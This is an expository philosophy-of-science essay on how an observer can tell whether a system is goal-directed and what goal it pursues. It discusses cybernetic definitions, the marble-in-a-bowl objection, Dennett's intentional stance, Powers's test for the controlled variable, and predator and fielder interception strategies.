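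r = (62.5 − 25) / (25 − 50) = −1.5.

If the target is at g, then 25 − g = −1.5(50 − g), which gives g = 40. The observer has found the direction of the light, although the machine will swing further away from it at every step. This works only because he assumes a fixed rule of correction. It also requires the machine to be making corrections, and the crouching cat is not making any.

Wimsatt, in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Richard Taylor and Scheffler aimed their objections mainly at the "black box" assumptions of the 1943 essay. If so, a cybernetician can answer some of them by examining the system's internal workings. Thomas Simon returned to the subject in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976), when philosophers had largely stopped discussing it. He pointed out that most writers on teleological terms, among them Braithwaite, Nagel and Sommerhoff,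 had tried to show that science could replace those terms with non-teleological ones. He named Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions.

There is a fairly simple cybernetic reply to the problem of the missing mouse. "Goal" can mean either the object a system pursues or the condition it is set to bring about. A thermostat set to 20 degrees still has a goal in the second sense if a broken window keeps the room at 12 all winter. Similarly, something in the cat might specify a caught mouse when there is no mouse to catch. Tugby reports that Frederick Adams and R. J. Faber explored a view of this kind, in which every goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal.

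Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally contain representations. For a thermostat, we could reply that "representation" just means a setting with which the device compares its input. But the setting alone doesn't determine what the thermostat is for. The dial is marked in degrees because of how someone connected the device, and the same switch could control the water level in a tank if a float operated it. An internal setting therefore explains how a system can have an unreached goal, but only partly solves the problem of several goals. Relying on it also means giving up the official method of 1943, unless an outsider can discover the setting by experiment, as the engineer William Powers later proposed.

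### Plasticity, persistence and a marble

Other writers kept to the system's behaviour but looked at more of it. The British biologist E. S. Russell drew up rules for what he called directive activity, and the Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* includes some of them. An organism may reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points, so the end is more constant than the method. If one method fails, the organism may rely more on another. The activity normally stops once it has reached its goal, as when a rat that has satisfied its appetite for a particular food stops eating it.

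Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) worked similar ideas into definitions that avoid words like "goal" and "end". Sommerhoff focused on how a response matches its circumstances. When a cat chases a mouse, for example, the cat would have gone left if the mouse had, and the outcome would have been the same. Braithwaite used "variancy" to mean the range of surrounding conditions in which a piece of behaviour would reach its end. The wider the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour.

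Tugby summarises the approach in two conditions. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range and so stays on course. A falcon is plastic because it will fly to its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it adjusts its flight when the prey moves or a tree is in the way. The conditions also apply to the regulation of body temperature, which keeps something constant rather than moving towards a target, so they avoid the problem with "final condition" in the 1943 definition.

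But a marble in a bowl satisfies them too. Bedau uses this example in *Goal-directed systems and the good* to show what he calls the equilibrium problem. The marble ends up at the bottom wherever on the side it is released, and it returns if it is flicked away. A pendulum disturbed by gusts of wind does much the same.

A cup of tea shows how closely such a system can resemble a controlled one. Let e be the difference between the tea's temperature and the room's. The tea cools at a rate proportional to that difference, so

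de/dt = −ke,

where k is a constant. Now let e be the error of a heating and cooling system whose output is proportional to its error, in a room that neither gains nor loses heat in any other way. The equation is the same. If k is 0.1 a minute, an error of 10 degrees falls to about 3.7 degrees after ten minutes in both cases. The tea is plastic, since hot tea and iced tea both end at room temperature, and persistent, since it returns there after someone adds boiling water. From a record of e alone, nobody could tell which of the two is regulating anything.

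The 1943 energy test doesn't solve this. Hot tea is active by that test because it gives out heat it stored earlier, while iced tea is passive. The marble is passive if gravity counts as external, but a pendulum with a battery-powered magnet beneath the bob supplies some of its own energy. Requiring feedback doesn't exclude these systems either, unless a "signal" is something more than a force that varies with position.

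Nagel thought that if marbles counted as having goals, the concept would apply to "well nigh all processes" and be superfluous. Bedau adds that defective systems would then have the wrong goals, since a faulty system may return just as reliably to a state it ought to avoid.

Nagel's solution was to require independent variables. In his sense, two variables are independent if, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment. A marble fails this test because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that returns it. Nagel was not entirely clear about which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tests several readings.

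| What has to be independent | What it correctly excludes | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | The marble and the simple pendulum | It admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| Two restoring forces | The rubber-band pendulum | It admits a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it, since gravity and magnetism both return the bob |
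| Two restoring forces that also work in coordination | The magnetic pendulum | It rejects the regulation of water in the blood, where kidneys and muscles each respond only to the concentration of water |
| The disturbing and the restoring variables | All these pendulums | It rejects most real goal-directed systems, whose responses have to match the disturbances |

The last failure led Nagel to a more careful version. A regulating system makes its responses depend on the disturbances, so he required the two to be independent except for the connection that the system itself creates. His example was James Watt's governor for steam engines, in which two weights spin round a shaft. If the engine speeds up, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of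 the weights, because only the machinery connects the two, not a law of nature.

Bedau replies that the balance of forces in the bowl also depends on how its parts are arranged. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer returns to the middle.

The two cases aren't quite alike, though, because unhitching the governor removes only the link by which the engine's speed affects the valve. The engine and valve still work, and the weights can still spin. Shattering the bowl removes the surface that pushed the marble back. We might therefore require that an experimenter could cut the route from the disturbance to the response while leaving both ends working. That would exclude the marble and the tea but admit the governor and, on the usual account of them, the kidneys.

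Bedau would probably answer with a more complicated pendulum, since he thinks no amount of complexity can produce a goal. In his example, a balloon holds up a steel bob on a rubber band, a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the length of the band. This shows that complexity isn't enough. But the traffic doesn't respond to the bob's position, so the extra machinery provides no route for information about the error to reach something that corrects it. The example leaves open whether requiring such a route would work, though an observer would have to know something about the system's parts to apply that requirement.

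Bedau concludes that the marble lacks a goal because its behaviour is of no value to anything. If a creature kept its balance using a marble-like organ in a bowl-like socket, the organ's return to the middle would help the creature, and the organ would be part of a goal-directed system even though it moved exactly as the marble does. Hans Jonas, in his critique of cybernetics, also made the needs of living things essential to purpose. But the weapon that hunts down innocent people is a problem for Bedau's view, because it pursues them as persistently as any other weapon would, even if their deaths benefit nobody.

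### What the cat would have done

These theories treat success as evidence of a goal. According to Tugby, Scheffler complained that an observer could ascribe goals only from the past outcomes of similar behaviour. Lowell Nissen later called these theories "trial and success" theories. The obvious way to handle the cat at the empty mouse hole is to ask what would have happened if there had been a mouse. Sommerhoff had already defined his terms using counterfactuals of this kind, and Nagel sometimes used them too.

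In the simplest version, as Tugby states it, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would have caught a mouse by persistent means had one appeared. He then shows that this definition fails for the same reasons as similar definitions of dispositions such as fragility and solubility.

The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the idea that a wire is live only if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. He imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact, so the wire is live until someone touches it, but no current would flow. Likewise, a cat may be waiting for a mouse even if it would lose interest in hunting when the mouse appeared, because its owner would immediately offer it salmon. Nissen had described such cases years before Martin did, including a man who wants to unlock a door but would give up at the sight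 of an intimidating lock.

David Lewis tried to save the definition of dispositions by requiring that, in the imagined situation, the object keep the internal property that underlies the disposition for as long as the process takes. For the cat, this would mean supposing that its state of mind doesn't change when the salmon arrives. But something outside the object can still interfere. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent it without changing the uranium. Douglas Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses, so that it generally wounds its victims instead of killing them. If we judge the bird's goal by what it does and would do, its goal is to wound them.

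Scheffler's cat also shows the opposite error. It would go after a bowl of cream if someone put one down, but it isn't crouching at the hole to get cream.

One can add the condition that nothing gets in the way. Tugby objects that a full list of possible obstacles would never end. And if an obstacle is whatever stops the cat from succeeding, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something prevented it.

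I think these examples are strong objections to an exact definition, but an observer who wants evidence doesn't need that precision. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. If the cat chased a mouse in ninety of a hundred varied situations, an occasional exception for a plate of salmon wouldn't matter much. Tugby mentions a worry that such proposals also become trivial, presumably because someone has to say which proportion is suitable.

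Ruling out the cream as the cat's goal needs a different test, since the cat might pursue it in all hundred cases. We can ask whether the cat would still be crouching at that hole if it had never smelled or heard a mouse there, and whether moving the cream would make it crouch somewhere else. These questions are about what the present behaviour depends on, rather than what might attract the cat next. They distinguish the mouse from the cream but probably not from a vole, though it isn't obvious that the cat's goal is that specific.

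Tugby recommends exploring the view that goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems, though he doesn't claim to have proved that no definition of it can succeed. On this view, statements about what such a system would do are true because it has the property, but the property doesn't consist in their being true. It might be a plastic and persistent disposition. A cat can be disposed to catch mice even if it never meets one, just as a fragile glass is disposed to break even if it never does.

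This view accounts for failure well and doesn't make goals depend on observers. But it doesn't help identify which goal a system has, since people who disagree about the mouse and the vole can each posit a suitable disposition. Tugby also admits that it is unclear whether the view can cover goals that are impossible to achieve. He leaves open how plastic and persistent a disposition has to be, and if the threshold is low, most or even all dispositions might count, including the marble's.

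### The intentional stance

Another possibility is to accept that the observer plays a part. In the crudest version of this view, a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if someone takes an interest in where it ends up. Bedau objects that there would then have been no goals before there were people, that undiscovered forms of life would have none now, and that a marble would acquire one as soon as somebody cared where it ended up.

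The American philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a better version from 1971 onwards. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of nature and the state of the materials. From the design stance, he assumes that the thing will work as designed, so that an alarm clock will ring at the time set on its dial. From the intentional stance, he treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Someone playing chess against a computer can't calculate the state of its circuits during the game, but he can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

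An observer can choose a stance but can't choose whether its predictions come true. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains this in terms of compression. A set of data contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than a list of every element. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. A group of five cells called a glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can say at once that in 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along, unless it runs into something, while someone who doesn't must work through all 400 steps cell by cell. The glider consists only of cells, but it moves this way whether or not anyone notices it.

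On Dennett's view, the 1943 phrase "may be interpreted" sets too weak a condition. A marble can be interpreted as wanting to be at the bottom of its bowl, but elementary mechanics predicts its path just as easily and in more detail. Attributing a goal to a thermostat helps a little in predicting what it will do. Attributing one to a cat helps far more, since nobody could predict a hunt from the cat's molecules. Dennett thus avoids all three of Bedau's objections. The pattern in an undiscovered animal's behaviour is already there, such patterns existed before there were people, and caring about a marble doesn't make it more predictable. But his account doesn't provide the sharp difference in kind that Bedau wants between systems that have goals and systems that only behave as if they did. Researchers have since tried to quantify such differences of degree with formal measures of goal-directedness.

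The missing mouse is no longer a problem, because an agent can have a false belief. Like Taylor, Dennett uses belief and desire, but he doesn't require them to be separate items inside the cat that cause it to crouch. He can also deal with the driver who mistakes Jones for Smith, if the observer watches for long enough. A driver who slows down when he sees the man's face, and later goes looking for Smith, is much better described as having been after Smith than after Jones.

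Dennett has only a partial answer to the problem of several goals. He concedes that nothing about a simple thermostat ties it to heat. Adding sensors and ways of acting reduces the number of interpretations that fit, but he accepts that two may still predict equally well, and he thinks there is then no further fact about which is right. Someone who believes, as Tugby does, that goals are real properties of systems will find this hard to accept. On Dennett's view, the usefulness of the intentional stance also depends on what the observer can calculate. The stance would save no effort for a being who could work out every molecule as easily as we recognise a cat, although Dennett insists that without it such a being would miss a pattern that is really there.

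The intentional stance is least useful when a system fails to do what it should. When a patient with purpose tremor reaches for a glass, an observer taking this stance can infer that he wants to drink and will steer the glass towards his mouth. To predict that he will spill the water, the observer needs to know how late the corrections to his movement come.

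## How can an outsider find out what a system is controlling?

William Powers, an American physicist and engineer, thought an outsider could discover a system's goal by disturbing one quantity after another and seeing which ones the system keeps steady. He learned to repair control systems during the Second World War and began applying engineering control theory to human behaviour in 1953. His central claim, which gave perceptual control theory its name, is that a control system controls what it senses, not what it does.

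### Steady input, varying output

Suppose a man uses a joystick to hold a spot of light on a mark while a computer keeps pushing the spot away. The input is the spot's distance from the mark as he sees it. It is the sum of the joystick's effect, which is his output, and the computer's effect, which is the disturbance:

input = output + disturbance.

His output depends on how far the input is from his reference value, which is 0 if he wants the spot exactly on the mark:

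output = G × (reference − input).

G, the gain, is the amount of output that each unit of error produces. Putting the second equation into the first gives

input = (G × reference + disturbance) / (1 + G).

If G is 50, the reference is 0 and the disturbance is 10, the input is 10/51, or about 0.2, and the output is about −9.8. If the disturbance changes to −10, the output rises to 9.8, but the input only moves to −0.2. With the disturbance back at 10, doubling the gain to 100 halves the error and changes the output only from −9.8 to −9.9. If the gain is 50 again and the man decides to hold the spot 20 units above the mark, the input settles at about 19.8.

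In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) derives the same result without assuming that the effects are proportional. He estimates that practised people in his experiments had a gain of at least 30.

Powers shows that a loop with such a high gain settles if the output moves only a small part of the way towards its calculated value at each step. Here the ideal fraction is 1/51, which takes the output to −9.8 in one step. If the man's output instead jumped to −500 as soon as the spot was 10 units off, his next correction would be larger still. The light-guided machine described earlier lost its target in the same way when it corrected by more than twice its error.

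When the gain is high, the output is almost exactly the reference minus the disturbance, whatever the gain. An experimenter who plots behaviour against a disturbance may therefore learn very little about the organism. Powers calls this the behavioural illusion. His example is a bird that has eyes fixed in its head and turns to follow a bug. The better the bird tracks the bug, the less the bug's image moves on its retina, so there is hardly any stimulus to trigger the precisely calibrated response that an observer seems to see. The exact match between bug and head comes from the geometry of sight. Similarly, if someone makes the joystick twice as powerful, the man's output halves to about −5, although nothing in him has changed.

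### The engineer's command and the system's own goal

Powers thought psychologists had missed all this because they made several mistakes in adopting the theory of servomechanisms. The most damaging was to misread the word "input". In Wiener's diagram of a feedback system, the arrow labelled "input" represents the reference value, and it meets the returning signal at a point where one is subtracted from the other. Engineers draw this arrow entering from outside because they build control systems for other people to set. Psychologists naturally took it for a stimulus. But information from the senses belongs on the feedback path, where Wiener's diagram shows no disturbances.

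Cziko, in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, compares a car's cruise control with a driver. Both monitor the speed and adjust the fuel, and neither needs to detect the hill or headwind that is slowing the car. But the cruise control has buttons for changing its target speed, while nobody else can set the driver's target directly. If a passenger asks him to slow down, he hears the request but may speed up to annoy her.

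Researchers made a related mistake in tracking experiments when they called the distance between the spot and the mark the "error". It is an error only if the person wants the distance to be zero. A pilot who is deliberately losing height, for example, keeps the artificial horizon away from the centre of the dial. When people aim for what the experimenter told them to, it is easy to forget that they could have aimed for something else. Powers also complained that researchers described behaviour by whichever of its effects interested them, even if the system couldn't sense that effect. He rejected the common view that control theory was just an analogy with machines, because the engineers of the 1930s had to study how people controlled things before they could build machines to take over.

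Some of this criticism applies more to Wiener's readers than to Wiener. The 1943 essay says that a person lifting a glass of water to his mouth chooses the result. But its definitions treat the goal as a source of signals, whereas a reference value is inside the system and doesn't depend on an outside object.

Powers says that nobody can set an organism's reference values from outside. That is true of setting them directly, as a driver sets a cruise control, but outside events can still change them. Cziko explains that the body's reference value for temperature rises during an infection, so a patient who is already warmer than normal feels cold and shivers until his temperature reaches the new value. An infected desert iguana can't warm itself from within, so it moves closer to a lamp.

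### Testing a guess

Powers's method for finding the goal is now called the test for the controlled variable. *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) described an early version. With the checks Powers added later, the test goes roughly as follows.

1. Guess a quantity that the system might be controlling.
2. Disturb it, gently enough for the system to be able to resist.
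3. Work out how much the quantity would have changed without any resistance, and compare this with how much it did change.
4. If the two are about the same, drop the guess and try another. If the quantity changed much less, check that the system's own actions opposed the disturbance.
5. Stop the system from sensing the quantity. If the guess is right, control should fail.
6. Try other kinds of disturbance, and revise the guess if the system doesn't resist them.

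Suppose a thermostat keeps a room, its own sensor and a wall thermometer at 20 degrees. We can find out which temperature it controls by disturbing them separately. If we warm the wall thermometer with a hand, nothing else happens. If we hold a lamp near the sensor, the furnace stays off and the room gets cold while the sensor stays close to 20. The sensor's temperature is therefore the controlled variable, and the room's temperature normally follows it.

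People are harder to test. Cziko imagines a man walking down the street, perhaps for exercise or to buy a newspaper. We could tell him that the shop has run out of papers but a machine in the other direction still has some. If he turns round, that supports the guess that he wants a newspaper. We could also offer him a lift. Refusing it would suggest that he is walking for exercise, but he might refuse because he distrusts strangers, so no single disturbance is enough. Powers and colleagues say that an observer can be fairly sure only after trying every kind of disturbance they can think of.

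Blocking the sensor also helps distinguish a control system from the marble in its bowl, which returns to the bottom without having a goal. Powers, in *Living Control Systems*, describes a gun barrel that feels as if it were set in concrete. When a sailor pushes it down, a motor pushes back after a deviation too small to see. Someone who only pushed might think the barrel was simply very heavy, but if the power failed, it would drop to the deck. The marble has no sensor or power supply that we could disconnect while leaving the bowl as it was. The test thus includes the kind of disconnection that distinguished Nagel's governor from the marble. It also requires the experimenter to know a little about the inside of the system, at least where its sensors are.

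### Six experiments with a control stick

Powers tried the test on practised participants who watched a screen and held a stick pivoted near the elbow. The stick moved a short bar of light up and down, and so did a slowly varying random signal from a computer. Participants could detect the signal only through its effect on the bar. Powers had used regular waves at first, but switched to random signals after a critic suggested that people were memorising the waves.

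In the first experiment, participants held the bar level with a row of dots, and it typically strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale. In the second, each person chose a different position and held the bar there just as well, which showed that the apparatus didn't determine the goal. In the third, they moved the bar in a slow rhythm. The stick also moved rhythmically when there was no disturbance, but when there was one, its movements became irregular while the bar kept its rhythm, though Powers judged this by eye.

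The fourth experiment tested the behavioural illusion. Powers changed the connection so that the stick had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as at the centre. Most people noticed nothing, but the curve relating their movements to the disturbance changed to the one the new connection required. In a more extreme version, the stick worked backwards near the centre, which made the feedback there positive. A few people complained that it was broken. They then learned to cross that region quickly, and controlled the bar normally on either side of it.

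The fifth experiment used four bars, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four, two in one direction and two in the other, and each person picked one to hold still. If Powers covered that bar with cardboard, the person could no longer control it, while covering the others made no difference. In the sixth, people controlled something more abstract, such as the difference in height between two bars or the alignment of three. Powers counted at least 16 such quantities on the screen. Since the stick could only move up and down, a person could control just one at a time.

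Powers reports the following typical correlations. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that the points fall exactly on a straight line when two quantities are plotted against each other, and 0 means that the quantities have no linear relation.

| Quantities compared | Size of the correlation |
|---|---|
| Stick and the disturbance to the controlled quantity | Above 0.99 |
| Controlled quantity and either the stick or its disturbance | Usually below 0.1 |
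| Stick and an uncontrolled quantity, or its disturbance | 0 to 0.8 |

The experimenter can pick out the controlled bar by comparing variances, which measure how widely quantities vary. If the stick and a disturbance each have a variance of 100 and are unrelated, the bar they both move should have a variance of 200. If they oppose each other with a correlation of −0.98, the bar's variance is only 4. A computer program that Cziko describes uses correlations instead. It can identify which of several numbers on a screen someone is steering, even if he is tracing his name with it, by finding the one least correlated with his mouse movements. This works only because the mouse affects every number, since a number unconnected to the mouse would also show a correlation near 0.

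The low correlation between the bar and the stick is surprising, since the person has only the bar as a guide. Powers concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down". Mansell and Carey, who advocate the theory, say in *A perceptual control revolution?* (2015) that it predicts no reliable statistical relation between input and output. That claim is too strong, because in the two equations above, with the reference at 0, the output is always −50 times the input, a correlation of −1. The correlation falls towards 0 if, as Powers's data suggested, the error determines the stick's speed rather than its position, because over a long run a fluctuating quantity has no correlation with its own rate of change. What people see is still related to what they do, but an experimenter has to look for the relation in the stick's speed.

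Powers also applied his equations to rats that press a lever for food. Suppose a rat keeps its supply at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, the rat will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it will press 40 times. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the rat will press half as often, and with two it will stop. Powers says that observations agree, at least in outline, except when a pellet takes so many presses that the effort itself disturbs the animal. Unless someone measures that disturbance separately, the exception could be used to explain away almost any failed prediction.

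### Loops above loops

In Powers's theory, one loop usually gets its reference value from another. The lowest level of the human hierarchy consists of 600 to 800 loops through the spinal cord, each of which controls the sensed strain in one tendon. A higher loop sets the strain that a lower loop should sense, rather than the amount a muscle should contract, and the lower loop produces whatever contraction is necessary. These higher loops get their reference values from loops above them, and several loops can share the same lower ones.

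We can move up the hierarchy to find out why Mr Smith is buying a newspaper (to check share prices, because he wants to retire at sixty) and down it to find out how (by walking to the shop, which he does by moving his legs). In principle we can apply the test to each goal, though it is easier to disturb his route to the shop than his retirement.

Powers eventually listed eleven types of perception, in ascending order: intensity, sensation, configuration, transition, event, relationship, category, sequence, program, principle and system. Each depends on those below it. A person can keep the same sequence while changing the sounds, for example by humming a rhythm and then drumming it on a table, but can't produce a sequence without something to put in order.

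Powers's list ranks the quantities that a system controls, whereas the 1943 tree by Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked acts by how the system used signals and how much it had to foresee. A thermostat controls an intensity, while someone who keeps two bars level controls a relationship. The list has no separate rank for prediction. Mansell and Carey describe a model of a baseball fielder who reaches the ball by controlling how its image moves across his retina, without calculating where it will land.

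On this scheme, a system's degree could be the highest type of quantity that it can keep steady against disturbance. For example, an experimenter could change the sounds in a rhythm and see whether an animal restores their order. This is more definite than an undefined "order of prediction", but the ranks are less secure. Powers and colleagues found their types partly by introspection, which they admit may lead to idiosyncratic errors. In 1960 they placed sequence directly above configuration, but Powers's 1988 list has four types between them. It can also be unclear which type of quantity someone is controlling. A person who keeps two bars level may be attending to a relationship between them, or just to the slope of an imaginary line.

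Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, asked 16 students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in an animated display. Mansell and Carey report that the more complex perceptions took longer to control even when the required movement was the same. This fits the hierarchy, but it also fits many other theories in which complex patterns take longer to recognise.

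### Where the test gives no answer

The test can't separate two quantities that always change together. Someone who keeps a cursor level with a target beside it could be controlling the vertical distance between them or the angle of the line that joins them. An experimenter can try to separate the two by moving the target further to the side, so that the same vertical distance produces a smaller angle. Worse tracking would then suggest that the person controls the angle, but tracking would also get worse if they controlled the distance and judged it less accurately across a wide gap.

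The test can also miss a goal when the system fails to control the quantity. If a disturbance is too strong, the quantity moves as much as it would have without resistance, and an observer may wrongly reject a correct guess. Someone with purpose tremor may even increase the error by trying to correct it. A slower or weaker disturbance can help, since the patient may still be able to resist it. But if a system is too damaged to resist any disturbance, the test cannot show that it ever had a goal.

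The test also doesn't reveal goals that a system isn't pursuing at the time. In the fifth experiment, three of the bars failed the test, although the same person could have controlled any of them a minute later. If we carry the cat away from the empty mousehole and it returns, or if we block its view and it moves to see the hole again, we have good evidence that it is keeping itself where it can watch, which is a lower goal in Powers's hierarchy. These disturbances may not reveal the higher goal, which remains unmet, because a cat waiting for a mouse may resist them in the same way as a cat waiting for a vole. The test improves on interpretation alone because a guess can fail it, but an observer still has to think of the right guess.

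### How strong is the evidence?

Most quantitative support for Powers's theory comes from tracking tasks. *A systematic evaluation of the evidence for perceptual control theory* (2020) found 13 studies, with a total of 53 participants, that had simulated tracking data with his kind of model. It concluded that people track to internal reference values, which differ between individuals, and that they act against disturbances. Models with several levels could also simulate complex tracking. But the studies covered a limited range of conditions, and none modelled the theory's proposed learning process for control systems. The review calls for more comparisons with other models and for tests on everyday tasks.

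Comparisons matter because a close match between a model and a person can be nearly automatic. Cziko reports a correlation of 0.986 between his own movements and those of a control model he had adjusted to match them. In another run, a participant's movements correlated −0.996 with the disturbance. If a person and a model each oppose the same disturbance that closely, their movements must correlate at about 0.984 or higher, however differently they work inside. This is the behavioural illusion again, and it affects evidence for control theory as much as for any other theory.

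Mansell and Carey cite some support from outside laboratory tracking tasks. Sergio Pellis and Heather Bell filmed rats and cockroaches protecting food from robbers and found that an animal with food varied its movements in ways that kept the robber at a minimum distance. A simulation that controlled this distance produced the same pattern.

The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, who have objected to the theory, hold that confidence in one's abilities improves performance. Jeffrey Vancouver used control theory to predict that confidence could also make people less attentive to their errors. In an experiment with an analytic game, he found that raising people's confidence made them perform worse, and later work repeated the result. These findings support the idea that errors are important in guiding behaviour, but they don't show which quantity the players were controlling or whether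 their goals are arranged in the hierarchy Powers proposed.

In the cerebellar experiments described earlier, both the patients and the healthy people corrected visible errors, so Powers's two equations could describe either group. To find out how the groups differed, the researchers had to measure the timing of responses at many frequencies, as well as whether the cursor stayed near its target.

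## Does the same behaviour always show the same kind of cognition?

A cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse is about to be, and Rosenblueth and colleagues took this as a sign that the cat extrapolates the mouse's path. But a cat could run the same line just by keeping the mouse at a constant bearing. If different mechanisms can produce the same movements, an observer who records only the movements may put an animal or a machine in the wrong class.

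### Interception without prediction

We can see why a constant bearing leads to a meeting by splitting each animal's velocity into a part along the line that joins them and a part across it. In the earlier example, the mouse runs across the line at 3 m/s. If the cat also moves across it at 3 m/s in the same direction, the line doesn't rotate. The cat's speed is 5 m/s, so it closes the gap at 4 m/s, since 3² + 4² = 5². The 12 m gap closes in 3 s, as it did when we calculated the meeting point. This time the cat only has to notice when the direction to the mouse starts to rotate, then turn until the rotation stops. It doesn't need to know the mouse's speed or distance.

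*Gravity and active acceleration limit the ability of killer flies* compares two steering rules of this simple kind. In pure pursuit, the fly measures the angle between its heading and the line to its target, and turns at a rate proportional to that angle. In proportional navigation, it turns at a rate proportional to how fast the line to the target is rotating. Pure pursuit leads to a chase from behind, while proportional navigation takes the fly towards the meeting point, although neither rule uses a future position.

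Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species*, reconstructed the hunting flights of a robber fly and a killer fly in three dimensions. Proportional navigation explained the interceptions of both, although the robber fly sees its prey against the open sky and the killer fly hunts at much closer range against clutter. Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020), in *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, had male blowflies chase a moving dummy. The flies followed the dummy in the horizontal plane and intercepted it in the vertical plane, but proportional navigation contributed almost nothing. Instead, they seemed to correct their heading towards a fixed angle from the target, 0 degrees horizontally and 23 degrees vertically. So at least two rules can produce interception, and neither requires the fly to extrapolate the target's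 path.

### How people catch a ball

A fielder running for a high ball seems more likely to rely on prediction, because the ball's path curves. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at 20 m/s upwards and 15 m/s forwards. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 m/s², it lands after 4 s, 60 m away. A fielder in line with the ball's path can watch the tangent of its angle of elevation, which is its height divided by its horizontal distance from him. The table gives this tangent for fielders standing still in three places.

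| Time | Ball's height | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For the fielder at 60 m, who is in the right place, the tangent rises by the same amount every second. For the fielder at 50 m, it rises faster and faster, and the ball will go over his head. For the fielder at 70 m, the rise slows down, and the ball will drop in front of him. A fielder can therefore run back when the rise speeds up and forwards when it slows down. If he keeps the rise steady, he reaches the ball just as it comes down. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

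The fielder doesn't need to know the strength of gravity to use the rule. If u is the ball's forward speed and g is gravity, the tangent of the ball's elevation angle from the landing place after t seconds is gt/(2u). Stronger gravity makes the tangent increase faster, but still at a constant rate. For balls that pass to one side, *The predictive outfielder* describes other rules, such as running so that the ball's image moves in a straight line or keeping its bearing constant. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* calls this prospective control because the fielder responds only to the ball's current motion.

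Some researchers nevertheless think that fielders predict where the ball will land. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* attributes to Chodosh and colleagues the view that a good fielder looks at the ball early, works out the landing point, runs there at full speed and waits. Waiting would be evidence against optical acceleration cancellation, because a fielder using that strategy reaches the spot only just in time.

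People can also intercept a ball after losing sight of it. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* cites experiments in which people hit balls they had seen only briefly. In *Catching What We Can't See*, participants used a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls, and the experimenters sometimes hid part of the flight. The balls moved under normal gravity, no gravity or double gravity. Participants underestimated how long the weightless balls would take and overestimated the time for those under double gravity, as they would if they expected Earth's gravity. They showed signs of this expectation even when they could see the whole flight, although they also used sight to correct their movements.

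These errors are good evidence for prediction in that task, because a rule that works at any constant gravity doesn't explain them. But the task involved moving a cursor rather than running across a field, and a fielder who could predict the ball's path might not do so while he can see the ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, also found that people don't use optical acceleration cancellation to judge whether a ball is catchable. A fielder may therefore use one method to decide whether to run and another to steer the run.

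More generally, a mixture of prediction and reaction is plausible because neither would work well alone. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* points out that nerve delays would make a purely reactive catcher late, while a purely predictive one would miss any target that changed course. *Computational elements of natural vision* describes a model that treats catching as a single problem of optimal feedback control. Such a model might explain why different rules fit different catches without supposing that the fielder switches rules.

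### What the dragonfly adds

Dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch between 83 and 97 per cent of the prey they fly at, according to the review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Analyses of hundreds of captures showed that several guidance rules fit their paths as well as proportional navigation, which researchers had long used to explain them. The dragonfly seems to line up its body with the prey's direction of flight and keep the prey within a cone of about 50 degrees overhead. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, cites evidence that the dragonfly holds a steady bearing only briefly, shortly before the capture.

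In 2015 Matteo Mischiati and colleagues measured a dragonfly's path and the position and orientation of its head and body as it chased prey. The dragonfly turned its head predictively to keep following the prey, and the angle between its head and body seemed to guide the turns that aligned its body with the prey's course. The researchers concluded that the dragonfly steers mostly by internal models of its body and the prey's motion, and uses vision to respond to the prey's unexpected moves.

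Mischiati and colleagues reached this conclusion by observing the animal from the outside. The flight path alone was consistent with several mechanisms, but more detailed behavioural evidence, including the movements of the head and body, gave them reason to prefer one. This supports the behaviouristic method, though the conclusion is still an inference from movements to a mechanism. Márquez and Treviño (2026), in *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, warn that different mechanisms can produce similar patterns of interception, and recommend combining behavioural evidence with computational models and recordings from the nervous system.

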